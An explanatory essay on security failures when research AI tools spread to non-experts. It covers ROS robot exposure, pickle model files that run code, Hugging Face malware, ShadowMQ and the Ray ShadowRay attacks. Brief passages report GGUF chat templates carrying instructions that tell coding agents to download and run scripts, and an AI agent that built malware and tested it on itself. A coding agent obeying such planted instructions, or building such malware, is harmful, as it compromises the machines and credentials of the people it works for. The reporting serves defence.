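# Security and access when research AI models and tools reach non-expert users

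## What research tools assume about their users

A research artefact is a model, dataset, program or demonstration that specialists build mainly for themselves or their colleagues. Much of the software and data behind modern AI began as research artefacts. A group wrote a tool it needed and shared it with people who understood it about as well as its authors did. Some of these artefacts then spread to companies, hobbyists and the public, who had never met the authors. Security problems often followed, even when the code had not changed, because the people, networks and files around it had.

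Inside a closed community a designer can take five things for granted:

- Known users: everyone who runs the tool is a colleague or a colleague's student, so anyone who misbehaves is easy to find and has a reputation to lose.
- Private network: the machines sit on a laboratory network that outsiders cannot reach, so a login would mostly repeat a check that the building and the network already provide.
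- Friendly inputs: files come from the operator's own experiments or from people down the hall, who gain nothing by building a file that attacks the program that opens it.
- Expert operator: whoever runs the tool helped to write it or can ask someone who did, so a dangerous setting can go without a warning.
- Agreed purpose: the group shares a project, and usually a funder and a set of ethics rules, so nobody needs to write down which uses are off limits.

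Logins, input checks and usage policies take time that a research group would rather spend on research. Leaving them out may well be the right choice when the only users are twenty people who share a corridor.

The phrase "trusted user" conflates trust, which is whether a person will do harm, with expertise, which is whether they can configure the tool safely. Someone who installs OpenClaw, a developer's agent that the public adopted, may mean no harm but have no idea which settings matter. A skilled attacker understands the settings but intends harm. Vetting applicants helps establish trust but not expertise. A better installer helps well-meaning beginners but does not stop attackers.

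It also matters whether a weakness is a coding error or a design decision. A coding error makes a program do something its developers never intended. They can fix it with a patch, and it often gets a CVE, a public catalogue number for a specific security vulnerability. A design decision that was sound in its first setting is harder to deal with, because the program is doing what its developers intended. Ray, a computing framework without a login, is an example. The developers may fairly reply that the tool works as documented, but that doesn't help someone whose machine has been taken over by a stranger.

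### Who can reach the program

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they can do and what the system should withstand. Research tools usually have one even if nobody wrote it down, since the five assumptions amount to a threat model that includes no attackers. A trust boundary is where data or requests pass from an untrusted source to a part of the system that acts on them, and designers put checks there. The most familiar check is authentication, which means verifying who is making a request before acting on it. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022), a paper on security tools for robots, defines authentication as proof of a claimed identity and distinguishes it from working out who an unknown party is. If a program has no authentication, anyone who can reach it can use it, so its security depends entirely on who can reach it.

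Who can reach a program may depend on a single setting. Every computer has an address, called localhost, that refers to itself. A program that listens only on localhost accepts requests only from the same machine, while one that listens on all network interfaces accepts requests over any connection the machine has. Researchers have a good reason to choose the wider setting, because it lets them use a powerful machine in the next room from a laptop. But if no firewall or router blocks outside traffic, the same setting makes the program an exposed instance, meaning a running copy that strangers can reach from the public internet.

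How bad that is depends on what the program does. The worst outcome is usually remote code execution, where an attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Attackers often do this by exploiting a coding error. But many research tools are designed to run code that users send them, so if there is no login, an attacker can run code through the tool's normal functions.

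### MIT's Incompatible Timesharing System

AI researchers have long built systems without protection, and for a while this worked. From the late 1960s, the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory ran the Incompatible Timesharing System (ITS), an operating system that let several people share one large computer. ITS had no password mechanism. Almost any user's program could read, change or delete anyone's files, and could overwrite the memory that held the operating system. In a section of *ITS Status Report* headed "Is Protection Necessary?", Eastlake (1972) answered, in effect, that it hardly was. He reported that hundreds of people had used the machine over many years with no significant problems from the lack of protection.

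Eastlake helped develop ITS and was defending his own design, so his claim of "no significant problems" deserves some caution. His argument is still good. Protection takes developers' time, gets in the way of most users, and tempts a few to try to defeat it for fun. He also said he might think differently if people often kept sensitive files on the machine, or if it were vital that the machine never stop. That is a threat model, and a more candid one than many later tools have had. It was also a threat model for a small site. Early on, ITS served six or seven people at its busiest. By 1972 it had 39 ports, and 16 simultaneous users were not uncommon.

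The laboratory also let in outsiders, whom it called tourists. Stallman (1986), in *RMS lecture at KTH (Sweden), 1986*, recalled that the staff hoped tourists would learn to program and start changing the operating system, which showed a real interest in joining. According to the GNU Project's *The Road to GNU*, at least two staff members and one MIT professor began as tourists. The laboratory relied on social checks instead of technical ones. Stallman said that anyone could watch what anyone else was doing, so someone usually noticed a troublemaker and someone usually knew who he was. If that failed, the staff cut off access from certain places for a while and waited for him to lose interest.

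The Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet, stretched this arrangement. *Why is there (still) spam...?* (Crocker, 2025) includes an email exchange in which Nigel Roberts recalls connecting from overseas in early 1978. The system offered him an account, and he accepted. Crocker, who was at the laboratory in 1967–68, recalls that the lack of security was deliberate. Any user could stop another user's program, which took the fun out of breaking in. He writes, with almost six decades of hindsight, that it seemed obvious this would work only in relatively small communities.

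The MIT AI Lab eventually adopted a similar approach. Its undated *Tourist Policy and Rules for Tourist Use of ITS Machines* attributes the stricter rules to home terminals and computer networks, which had changed how many tourists there could be and how they got in. Early tourists typically knew a member of the laboratory personally and used a terminal on the premises. Under the new rules, each tourist had an account with a password and an advisor on the staff, and was supposed to stay off the machine between 9 a.m. and midnight on weekdays. The files still had no protection, and according to the document, crashing the machine took "no great cleverness". The laboratory was trying to use administrative rules to ensure that it knew its users again, on a system whose design still depended on that.

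By Stallman's account, this openness ended without an attack. In the early 1980s private companies hired away most of the programmers, and the academics who remained chose a commercial system for the next machine, Twenex, which came with security switched on. Stallman disliked it intensely. He observed that its designers had assumed security would be on, so they added nothing else to stop users from doing damage by accident. As a result, nobody could simply switch security off and get the old openness back. This problem applies well beyond MIT, and the same difficulty arises in reverse when someone has to add protection to a system that developed without it.

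### The Robot Operating System

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a software framework for building robots, which the company Willow Garage introduced in 2007. A ROS robot is a collection of small programs called nodes. One node might read the camera and publish the images under a named topic, and another might subscribe to that topic and steer the wheels. A central program, the master, keeps a directory of which nodes publish each topic. To receive camera images, a node looks up the publisher's address through the master, then connects to the publisher directly.

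No step in this sequence involved a login. A machine that could reach the master could list everything on the robot, and if it could also reach the other nodes it could read the sensors and send commands to the motors. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) describes leaving security out as a conscious choice by designers who had no clear model of the threats and knew they were not security experts. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019), a design document for the successor system, explains that robotics depends on experimentation, so ROS 1 put the flexibility to swap parts in and out above everything else, including security.

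To count how many of these masters were open to the world, DeMarinis and colleagues at Brown University probed all of the roughly 3.7 billion public internet addresses under the older IPv4 numbering on port 11311, the master's default. They discarded machines that also answered on a port that should have been closed, since some networks answer everything to confuse scanners. They then sent the remaining machines an ordinary web request, to which a ROS master replies with a recognisable error. They sent ROS commands only to machines that passed these checks, and used only commands that list what is there. They ran the scan three times between December 2017 and January 2018.

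| What the host appeared to be running | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with sensors and actuators | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Simulator only | 37 | 32 | 21 |
| Sensors only | 24 | 28 | 18 |
| Master with nothing attached | 37 | 29 | 26 |
| Other or unclassified | 27 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 144 | 122 | 102 |

The hosts were spread over 28 countries, and more than 70% of them had addresses at universities or research institutions. Many hosts turned up more than once (41 of them in all three scans), and most were not robots, so these totals do not add up to 368 robots. The group also had to guess the categories from topic names, because it did not open any sensor feed without permission. Each scan will have missed some robots, because many came online for only a few hours or days.

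The scan also found robots belonging to the researchers who ran it. They had opened port 11311 on a laboratory router so that they could operate their Baxter, a two-armed research robot, from another site. Nobody closed the port when the project ended, and the robot stayed reachable for several months. When the researchers tested it from outside, they could not see through its camera, but they could send positions to its joints and change its arm's control settings, which could have made the arm swing unexpectedly. The expert-operator assumption is weaker than it looks even inside a laboratory, because it requires experts to remember every temporary change they make, and even these highly expert operators forgot to close a port.

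With the owners' consent, the group also took over Herb2, a robot at the University of Washington. They viewed its camera images at 1.5 frames a second and made it speak, using a package the Washington laboratory had published. Moving the neck took longer because ROS rejects a command unless both sides have the same definition file, and the group had to ask the laboratory for that file, which it had never released. The delay was a side effect of a compatibility check, and the group suspected that an attacker might be able to reconstruct the file.

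The researchers found no harm. They left a server listening on port 11311 to see who else was scanning, and the only scan it detected was their own. They acknowledged that one server proves very little. Their 2018 measurements showed that the ROS design left robots exposed, but there was no known attack on these robots.

ROS 2, the successor, could have done better. Its developers built it on the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an existing communication standard with extensions for authentication, access control and encryption. They gathered the tools for using these extensions under the name SROS 2, but left security off by default. It is still off by default in the current long-term release, Lyrical Luth, which came out in May 2026 and will have support until May 2031, according to the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* According to the ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 Security*,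 the operator must generate keys and signed permission files and then set a variable to turn security on. Even then, a node with missing or faulty credentials starts without protection unless the operator sets a second variable to "Enforce". Fazzari notes that protected nodes will not talk to an unprotected one, which limits the damage, but an operator who has set only the first variable could easily believe that everything on the robot is secure.

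A related default is that a ROS 2 node searches for others on every machine on its local network, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Improved Dynamic Discovery*. The developers intend to narrow this to localhost in future versions, according to the documentation's *Function rcl_get_automatic_discovery_range*. In the forum thread *Proposal : Restrict DDS to localhost by default*, a reply written before an earlier release explains the delay by saying that someone would have to work out which combinations failed and that the core team had other work. A later poster asked for the change in time for Lyrical and did not get it. So much already relies on the open setting that I would not quite call this negligence. It is the reverse of Stallman's difficulty with Twenex.

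Optional security also depends on people turning it on. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a survey of the ROS community in which 73% of participants thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26% said their organisations had invested anything. They think part of the reason is that the tools are too hard to use. A robot security firm funded their paper, so they had some interest in that conclusion, but it is supported by an older edition of the ROS 2 documentation, in which *Setting up security* is rated "Advanced".

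Turning on all of SROS 2's security features does not solve the problem either. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes 2022 research that found three design weaknesses in SROS 2 that could let users keep access they should have lost. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) notes that SROS 2 protects messages once they are inside the communication system but cannot verify that a sensor reading was true to begin with. By then, ROS 2 was running in warehouses, on farms and in self-driving software, outside the laboratories where someone would have noticed an odd reading and checked it.

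### What scale does to a small error rate

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 experts install a tool and 0.5% of them misconfigure it so that strangers can get in. That leaves one exposed instance, which a colleague will probably spot. If the tool becomes popular and 1,000,000 people install it, and 3% of them make the same mistake, 30,000 instances are exposed.

Most of the increase in exposed instances comes from the growth in installations, not from less careful new users. The error rate rose six-fold, while the number of installations rose 5,000-fold. If all million users had been as careful as the original experts, 5,000 instances would still be exposed. Better instructions could at most bring the number down towards that level. A secure default, a protective setting that is on unless the user turns it off, can reduce it further because it also protects users who never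 open the settings.

Scanning the entire address space takes an attacker about the same effort whether it turns up one open machine or 30,000. DeMarinis and colleagues needed seven weekdays for each scan, working from one machine on a campus network and deliberately going slowly to avoid causing trouble.

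## Model files that can run code

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. For years, the usual file format for models could also contain code that ran when someone opened the file, though people who download a model tend to think of it as data, like a photograph. This was tolerable when researchers swapped files with colleagues, but it became dangerous when strangers began to supply them.

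To save a model, a program turns the objects in its memory into a string of bytes, a process called serialisation. Loading the model reverses this process. Python, the main language of AI research, includes a module called pickle that can easily save almost any Python object. PyTorch, the leading library for building models, adopted pickle, and it became the standard way to share models.

Pickle stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of pickle in model files, describes how Python runs these instructions on a small built-in interpreter, the Pickle Machine. The interpreter keeps a stack, a pile of values that each instruction can add to or take from. Some instructions put a simple value such as "false" on the stack. Others import a function by name from the software on the computer, or call that function and put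 the result on the stack. When the instructions finish, the value on top of the stack is the loaded object.

Pickle files contain function calls because some objects can't be rebuilt without them. For example, a model object might contain only the name of another file where its weights are stored, so Python has to call a function that reads that file. Pickle therefore lets whoever designs a class specify a function and its arguments, writes both into the saved file, and calls the function at loading time. But pickle will also call a function that runs system commands. People have been publicising this danger since 2011, so the model builders who adopted pickle had plenty of warning, but they faced few attackers.

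### From download to execution

An attack through a pickled model goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker takes a working model and adds a few instructions to its file, which import a function that runs system commands and call it with a command of the attacker's choice.
2. They upload the file to a model hub, a website where people share models. Hugging Face is the largest.
3. A user downloads the file. Nothing has happened yet.
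4. The user follows the model's documentation and calls a library's loading function, which passes the file to pickle.
5. The Pickle Machine reaches the added instructions and runs the command with the user's own permissions, so it can read whatever the user can read.
6. The Pickle Machine then carries on and rebuilds the model, which may work perfectly.

The attack happens before the user asks the model anything. Malicious models on Hugging Face have collected details of the victim's machine, stolen credentials, or opened a connection that let the attacker run commands. Kellas and colleagues cite research that found that the rate of malicious uploads rose five-fold from one year to the next, and write that almost all malicious models on the site use pickle.

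A model file can be dangerous even when it comes from someone the user knows. *BC-Breaking Change*, a 2024 notice to PyTorch users by mikaylagawarecki, gives the example of an intern at ByteDance, presumably known to his colleagues, who attacked the company's training runs. One of his methods was to plant code in checkpoints, the snapshots saved during a run.

### Safetensors and the code beside the weights

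Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header, written in a plain text format called JSON, lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of numbers in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The loader reads the header and copies bytes. It never looks up a function, so an attacker has nowhere to put a function call. The program that reads the file could still contain a coding error, but developers can patch that. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined the format and that people in the field consider it secure.

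This protects only the loading of the weights. It doesn't show who produced them or whether someone trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. It also has no effect on the other files that come with a model, which often include code.

A model with a new design needs code that the standard libraries do not yet have, so its developers put Python files in the model's repository (the folder where a hub keeps it). Hugging Face's libraries run these files only if the user sets the option `trust_remote_code` to `True`. An expert can read the code first, but someone who copies the setting from a tutorial may not know that they have agreed to run a stranger's program.

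In November 2026 the security firm JFrog found an account that had published a fake Llama model on Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The model's configuration file directed the loading library to the attacker's Python code, which ran before the library read any weights if trust_remote_code was on. A later upload contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The damage seems to have been slight. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. An AI agent had built the model and tested it on itself, and the only stolen data JFrog found was the agent's own.

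Users who leave the option off rely on the library to block a model's code. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reported that researchers at Zafran Labs found three ways around this protection in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models. Diffusers fetched a model in two requests to the hub and checked the user's permission only after the first. An attacker who could hide code until the second request could run it on the machine of a user who had refused permission. The developers fixed all three flaws in version 0.38.0 in early May 2026.

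In GGUF, a format popular for running language models on home computers, the problem has been the chat template, a short script stored with the weights that arranges the user's message before the model reads it. In November 2026 the security site malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). In two of them, the attacker had attached a Windows spying program to the end of the file, after the weights, in a part that the software that runs models doesn't read. The attacker had also altered the template so that the model would start every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The templates in the other three models contained instructions for coding agents, AI programs that can run commands themselves,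 to download and run a script.

Malspark's headline overstates its evidence by counting the downloads as victims. The attacker added the altered template to the two Windows models on 26 November, a day before malspark's count, so earlier downloads contained the spying program but nothing to set it off. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, points out that even after that, chatting with the model infected nobody; the user had to run the suggested command. An expert would find it very odd for a model to begin every answer with a system command, but a beginner might take it for a setup step.

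### Restricted loading in PyTorch

Too many existing models used pickle for PyTorch's developers to abandon it, so they wrote a stricter version of the Pickle Machine. When the weights_only option is on, the loader accepts only functions on a short approved list, enough to rebuild ordinary blocks of numbers, and stops with an error if the file calls for anything else. The option appeared in PyTorch 1.13 in late 2022 but was off by default, so it protected only people who already knew about the danger. The developers turned it on by default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

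They knew this would break things. As mikaylagawarecki explained, files that contain a whole model object now fail to load, and files with some other kinds of data load only after the user approves extra functions by hand. A beginner who gets this error can approve a function they have never heard of or switch the protection off, but is poorly equipped to judge whether either is safe.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often this happens in the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. Of the 1,426 they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that needed a function outside PyTorch's approved list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries avoid the error by turning the restriction off themselves. Flair, a text-processing library, does this because its models need functions outside the list. A Flair user can therefore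 have a recent version of PyTorch, change no settings, and still load pickle files with no restriction.

The restricted mode has had flaws of its own. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that in version 2.5.1 and earlier an attacker could run code through a model file even when weights_only was on. The cause seems to have been that PyTorch passed files in one of its other formats to a separate loader that the restriction did not cover. OSV's *PyTorch*, a copy of the original advisory, notes that PyTorch's documentation had described this mode as safe. The flaw mattered only to people who had turned the mode on, since everyone else on those versions was already loading pickle files without restriction. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and turned the mode on by default.

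A flaw published in January 2026, CVE-2026-24747, affected people who relied on the new default. According to GCVE's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory during a restricted load, which might let an attacker run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, but in June 2026 Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of that operating system as vulnerable. In March 2026, ez-lbz claimed in the vulnerability report *Submit #774681* that a separate PyTorch loading function could fall back to unrestricted pickle without warning the user.

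Changing the default was still a large improvement. Unrestricted pickle runs instructions by design, whereas both flaws in the restricted mode were coding errors that the developers have fixed.

### What scanners miss

Pickle is still common even though safer formats exist. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at all 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in about 44.9% of them. Many of these repositories also offered a safetensors copy, and download counts don't show which file a person loaded, so 44.9% is not the share of users at risk. But repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on the site. The study is a year and a half old, and the share may have fallen since.

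Developers who modify a safetensors model can also add pickle files to it. The group found altered versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an added pickle file of training settings, although the original models were all released as safetensors.

Users who cannot load a model in restricted mode have to rely on scanners, which flag files that appear malicious. Most scanners read a file's instructions without running them, list the functions the file would import, and check that list against a denylist of dangerous functions. Hugging Face shows the results of such scans on each model's page. The research tool ModelTracer instead loads the model and checks for suspicious requests to the operating system.

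Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two restricted loaders on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. They had built one of the loaders, PickleBall, themselves.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file, uses a denylist | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches, uses a denylist | 40 | 0 |
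| PyTorch's restricted mode | Allows a fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allows a list made for each library | 0 | 51 |

Both tools missed malicious models because of how they look for attacks. Five of the nine that got past ModelScan used dangerous functions that were not on its denylist. Python has a huge number of functions, and an attacker needs only one dangerous function that the list omits. Three others used a permitted function to load a further file that contained the real attack. In the last one, an early "stop" instruction ended the scan before it reached the malicious part. Loading that model normally would not have run its payload, but another malicious file could have triggered it. ModelTracer looked for new programs, network connections and changes to file permissions, so it missed models that read or wrote files without doing any of these.

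Miss rates for new attacks could well be higher than these. The group took 82 of its 84 malicious models from collections of files that scanners had already flagged, so those 82 could hardly include malware that every scanner had missed. It built the other two to get past scanners.

Restricted loaders have the opposite weakness, which is that they refuse harmless models. PyTorch's restricted mode stopped every malicious model but also refused 95 harmless ones, or 37.7%. This rate is higher than the 15.4% in the survey of popular repositories because the researchers deliberately chose libraries with their own model classes. All 95 came from four libraries, including flair and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO.

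PickleBall tries to tailor the list of approved functions to each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model of that type would need, and blocks all others. In the test it loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, against 62.3% for PyTorch's restricted mode, and added a median of 1.75% to the loading time. It still failed on most of the YOLO models, partly because some of them referred to the same functions by inconsistent names. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work. An attacker might still be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, although the researchers knew of no such attack. Allowing only the functions a model needs still seems better than trying to list every dangerous one, provided that someone other than the user draws up the list.

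### ShadowMQ and the copied code

Pickle was also used in places where no user opens a file. An inference server runs a model and answers requests, often by splitting the work between several processes that exchange messages. Many of these servers use a messaging library called ZeroMQ, whose Python version has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. This is reasonable if every message comes from another part of the same server. But if a stranger can reach the connection, they can send a pickle containing their own instructions, and the server will run them.

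Oligo Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack, noticed the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Anyone who could reach the relevant connection could use it without logging in. Oligo then found nearly identical code in servers from several other organisations and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings in November.

The projects had the same flaw because their developers had copied code from one another. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a widely used inference server, began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". vLLM is another inference server, and Modular's Max Server contained code from both. Copying is normal in open-source software and saves a lot of work. But developers who use a shared library get its fixes when they update it, while a copied file keeps its flaws until someone remembers where it came from and fixes it too.

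| Project | Response, according to Oligo |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Moved to a newer engine without the flaw, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on who sent each message, May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with a different message format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Had not fixed it when Oligo published |

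Meta and Modular stopped treating messages as instructions, so it matters much less who sends them. Nvidia added authentication, but anyone who gets the secret key may still be able to attack the server. Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable. It is a research framework, and its developers may never have meant it for public use.

Oligo showed on video that it could take over TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, but it did not describe any real attack that used the flaw. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but it identified them by a greeting that any ZeroMQ program sends, and many of those programs have nothing to do with AI or pickle. Oligo says some clearly belonged to working inference servers but does not say how many.

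### The advice to load only trusted files

Developers usually respond to these risks by telling users to load only files they trust. The Diffusers maintainers told people who could not update immediately to load only trusted files that had been audited. This advice doesn't help the operator of a server with the ShadowMQ flaw, who has no file to choose. For downloads, it is sensible but limited. Someone who downloads models only from the official accounts of well-known companies will probably never encounter a malicious one. Malicious files also seem to be rare. Malspark's five amounted to about one in every 650,000 repositories.

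But people choose repositories by searching for a name they have heard or looking at what is popular, and attackers know this. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks someone had uploaded an imitation under the account name Open-OSS, copying OpenAI's description almost word for word. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours.

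The attackers had probably manufactured that popularity. The security firm HiddenLayer, which identified the fake on 7 May, said the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* adds that most of the likes came from automated accounts. So 244,000 is not a count of victims, and none of these reports gives one. The case shows how easily an attacker can fake the evidence a beginner would use to decide whom to trust.

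The fake repository didn't need pickle, either. Its instructions were to download the repository and run a setup script, a normal way to install research software. On Windows, the script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and that command started a chain of downloads ending in a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attackers could change it without editing the repository, and anyone who inspected the repository would not have found the final program.

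Experts also use popularity as evidence that a model is safe. When Kellas and colleagues needed harmless models for their test, they favoured frequently downloaded ones, though they also checked scanner results and investigated unexpected functions by hand. Model signing, in which a publisher attaches a cryptographic proof of origin, would give users evidence that is harder to fake than a download count, but they would still need to know that OpenAI's account is "openai" and not "Open-OSS".

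Auditing a model file properly takes far more work than most users could do. One flair model with over a million downloads carries a warning on Hugging Face that some of its functions look suspicious. Kellas and colleagues could establish that it was harmless only by going through the file's operations by hand and then reading the source code of the library that made it.

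## Ray, a computing framework without a login

Ray is open-source software that spreads a Python program over many computers. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its creators later founded Anyscale, which maintains it. Training a large model takes more memory and processing power than one machine has, and Ray lets someone with modest Python skills use a hundred machines almost as if they were one. It became popular well outside universities, and Oligo's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that Anyscale names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the organisations that run it in production.

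A Ray cluster is a group of machines, called nodes, that run Ray. A head node keeps track of the others and assigns them work. A researcher can send a command to the cluster through an interface called Ray Jobs, which shares a port with the dashboard, a web page that shows what the cluster is doing. Ray then runs the command. For most of its history Ray did not check who had sent a command, and it still doesn't check what the command does. Ray's *Security* explains that the software does not distinguish an experiment from the installation of a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. Ray also uses a variant of pickle to pass Python objects around, so Jobs is not the only way to run code on a cluster.

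All this is safe if only colleagues can reach the cluster, but the developers knew early on that outsiders would sometimes be able to reach it too. An early, undated edition of Ray's *Security* told users to run Ray on a secure network with no public ports, but said this was "not always feasible". It offered an optional password for Redis, a database Ray then relied on. The dashboard and Jobs did not get a login until November 2025.

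### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing login, which the company denied was a vulnerability, "or even a bug". It gave its reasons in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023).

Anyscale argues that Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who can reach the dashboard can already run code. One of the five reports described a malformed web request that made the dashboard run an attacker's commands. Anyscale fixed this but called it a bug rather than a vulnerability, since the same person could have submitted the same commands as an ordinary job. That is correct as far as it goes, because the flaw added little to what an attacker could already do without a login.

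Anyscale also argued that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster, so operators must keep untrusted machines away from it. This describes the design accurately, but it doesn't ensure that clusters are protected. Oligo found many templates for deploying Ray in the cloud that made the dashboard listen on all network interfaces and also forwarded its port, which could expose a machine to the internet without the operator choosing to. Oligo also criticised Ray's own guide to Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing groups of servers, for encouraging people to expose the dashboard. The industry experts it consulted did not know that the dashboard had a Jobs interface.

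The last premise was that a login could do harm, because operators might trust it too much and end up with what Anyscale called a "facade of security". This is the weakest part of the case, since Anyscale's own paid service already had authentication switched on. The worry has some basis, though, because the login that Ray eventually got is too weak to protect a cluster on the open internet by itself. In the same post, Anyscale acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release.

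Oligo's reply was mainly about who gets warned. Many companies find dangerous software with scanners that check what is installed against lists of CVEs. When a vendor contests an entry, the CVE Program marks it "disputed" without taking a side, and many scanners then skip it. In early 2024 Google's open-source vulnerability database had no entry for the missing login. An operator could scan a cluster, get a clean result and not know that strangers could run programs on it. Oligo called the flaw a "shadow vulnerability" and named it ShadowRay, a name it later also used for the attacks.

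The original advisory from Bishop Fox (2023) also caused confusion because it swapped the CVE numbers of the missing login and a flaw that Anyscale did fix. Bishop Fox corrected the mistake on 4 December, but anyone using the first version could have concluded that the login problem was solved.

Oligo sells software that monitors running programs, which is also the remedy it recommends, so it has a commercial reason to stress what scanners miss. Its argument has also weakened since its report. A few weeks later, on 19 April 2024, the scanner company Tenable published a check for the flaw, *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024). Google's database now has an entry, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and still records the vendor's objection. But a second, larger campaign followed these improvements, so missing warnings can't have been the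 whole problem. Warnings were also of limited use because no version of Ray fixed the flaw.

### The first ShadowRay campaign

Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters. The affected organisations included medical companies, video analytics firms and universities. Oligo could see what the attackers had done partly because the dashboard keeps a history of the jobs a cluster has run. No login was needed to read that history or to run new jobs.

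Most of these clusters were mining cryptocurrency for the attackers. Mining earns digital coins by doing large amounts of computation, and AI clusters suit it because they have many graphics processors (GPUs). Many of the clusters also had reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's machine to the attackers that let the attackers keep running commands on it.

The job histories showed that attackers had repeatedly copied the file in which Linux keeps scrambled passwords. Oligo also found database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. For most of these, it established only that an intruder could have taken them. A Hugging Face token might let an attacker replace a company's published model with a malicious one that attacks the people who download it.

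It is uncertain when the attacks began. Oligo often says that they had gone on for at least seven months, since 5 September 2023. That date comes from internet records showing that an address involved in the attack had been accepting connections on the relevant port since then. But an open port does not show that a break-in had occurred, and the first miner Oligo found dates from 21 February 2024. The evidence therefore supports about five weeks of mining, though seven months is possible.

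Oligo also estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars, though nobody measured an actual loss. The most expensive GPU machine it cites costs $858,480 a year to rent from Amazon, so it would take more than 1,100 of them running all year to reach a billion. Oligo traced one of the attackers to a mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings, where the attacker ranked 148th of 3,216. That would be a surprisingly low rank for someone with that much hardware, although attackers can use several pools.

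Anyscale responded the same month with *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, which described the victims' clusters as "misconfigured" and offered a tool to check for exposure. A script on the cluster sends a list of Ray's ports to an outside server, which tries to connect to them. This is more useful than reading the cluster's settings because it shows whether outsiders can connect. Anyscale acknowledged that the tool can still miss an exposed cluster if a router forwards traffic from a differently numbered port.

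### ShadowRay 2.0

By November 2025 different attackers were exploiting the same missing login. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how Oligo found the active campaign when it looked at exposed clusters again, after noticing that some of its customers ran Ray. Those customers were unaffected. The attackers kept their scripts in a public repository on GitLab, a site for sharing code, so the researchers could follow their edits day by day. GitLab removed the repository on 5 November. By 10 November the attackers were on GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

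The attackers first sent Ray dashboards across the internet a harmless job that made any cluster running it contact an address they controlled. This showed them which clusters were worth attacking. They then used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every node, which needed no further break-in because the scheduler is designed to distribute programs to nodes. When a script failed, they could read the error message in the dashboard, as a legitimate user would, and correct the script. Comments left in some of these scripts suggest that a language model wrote the scripts.

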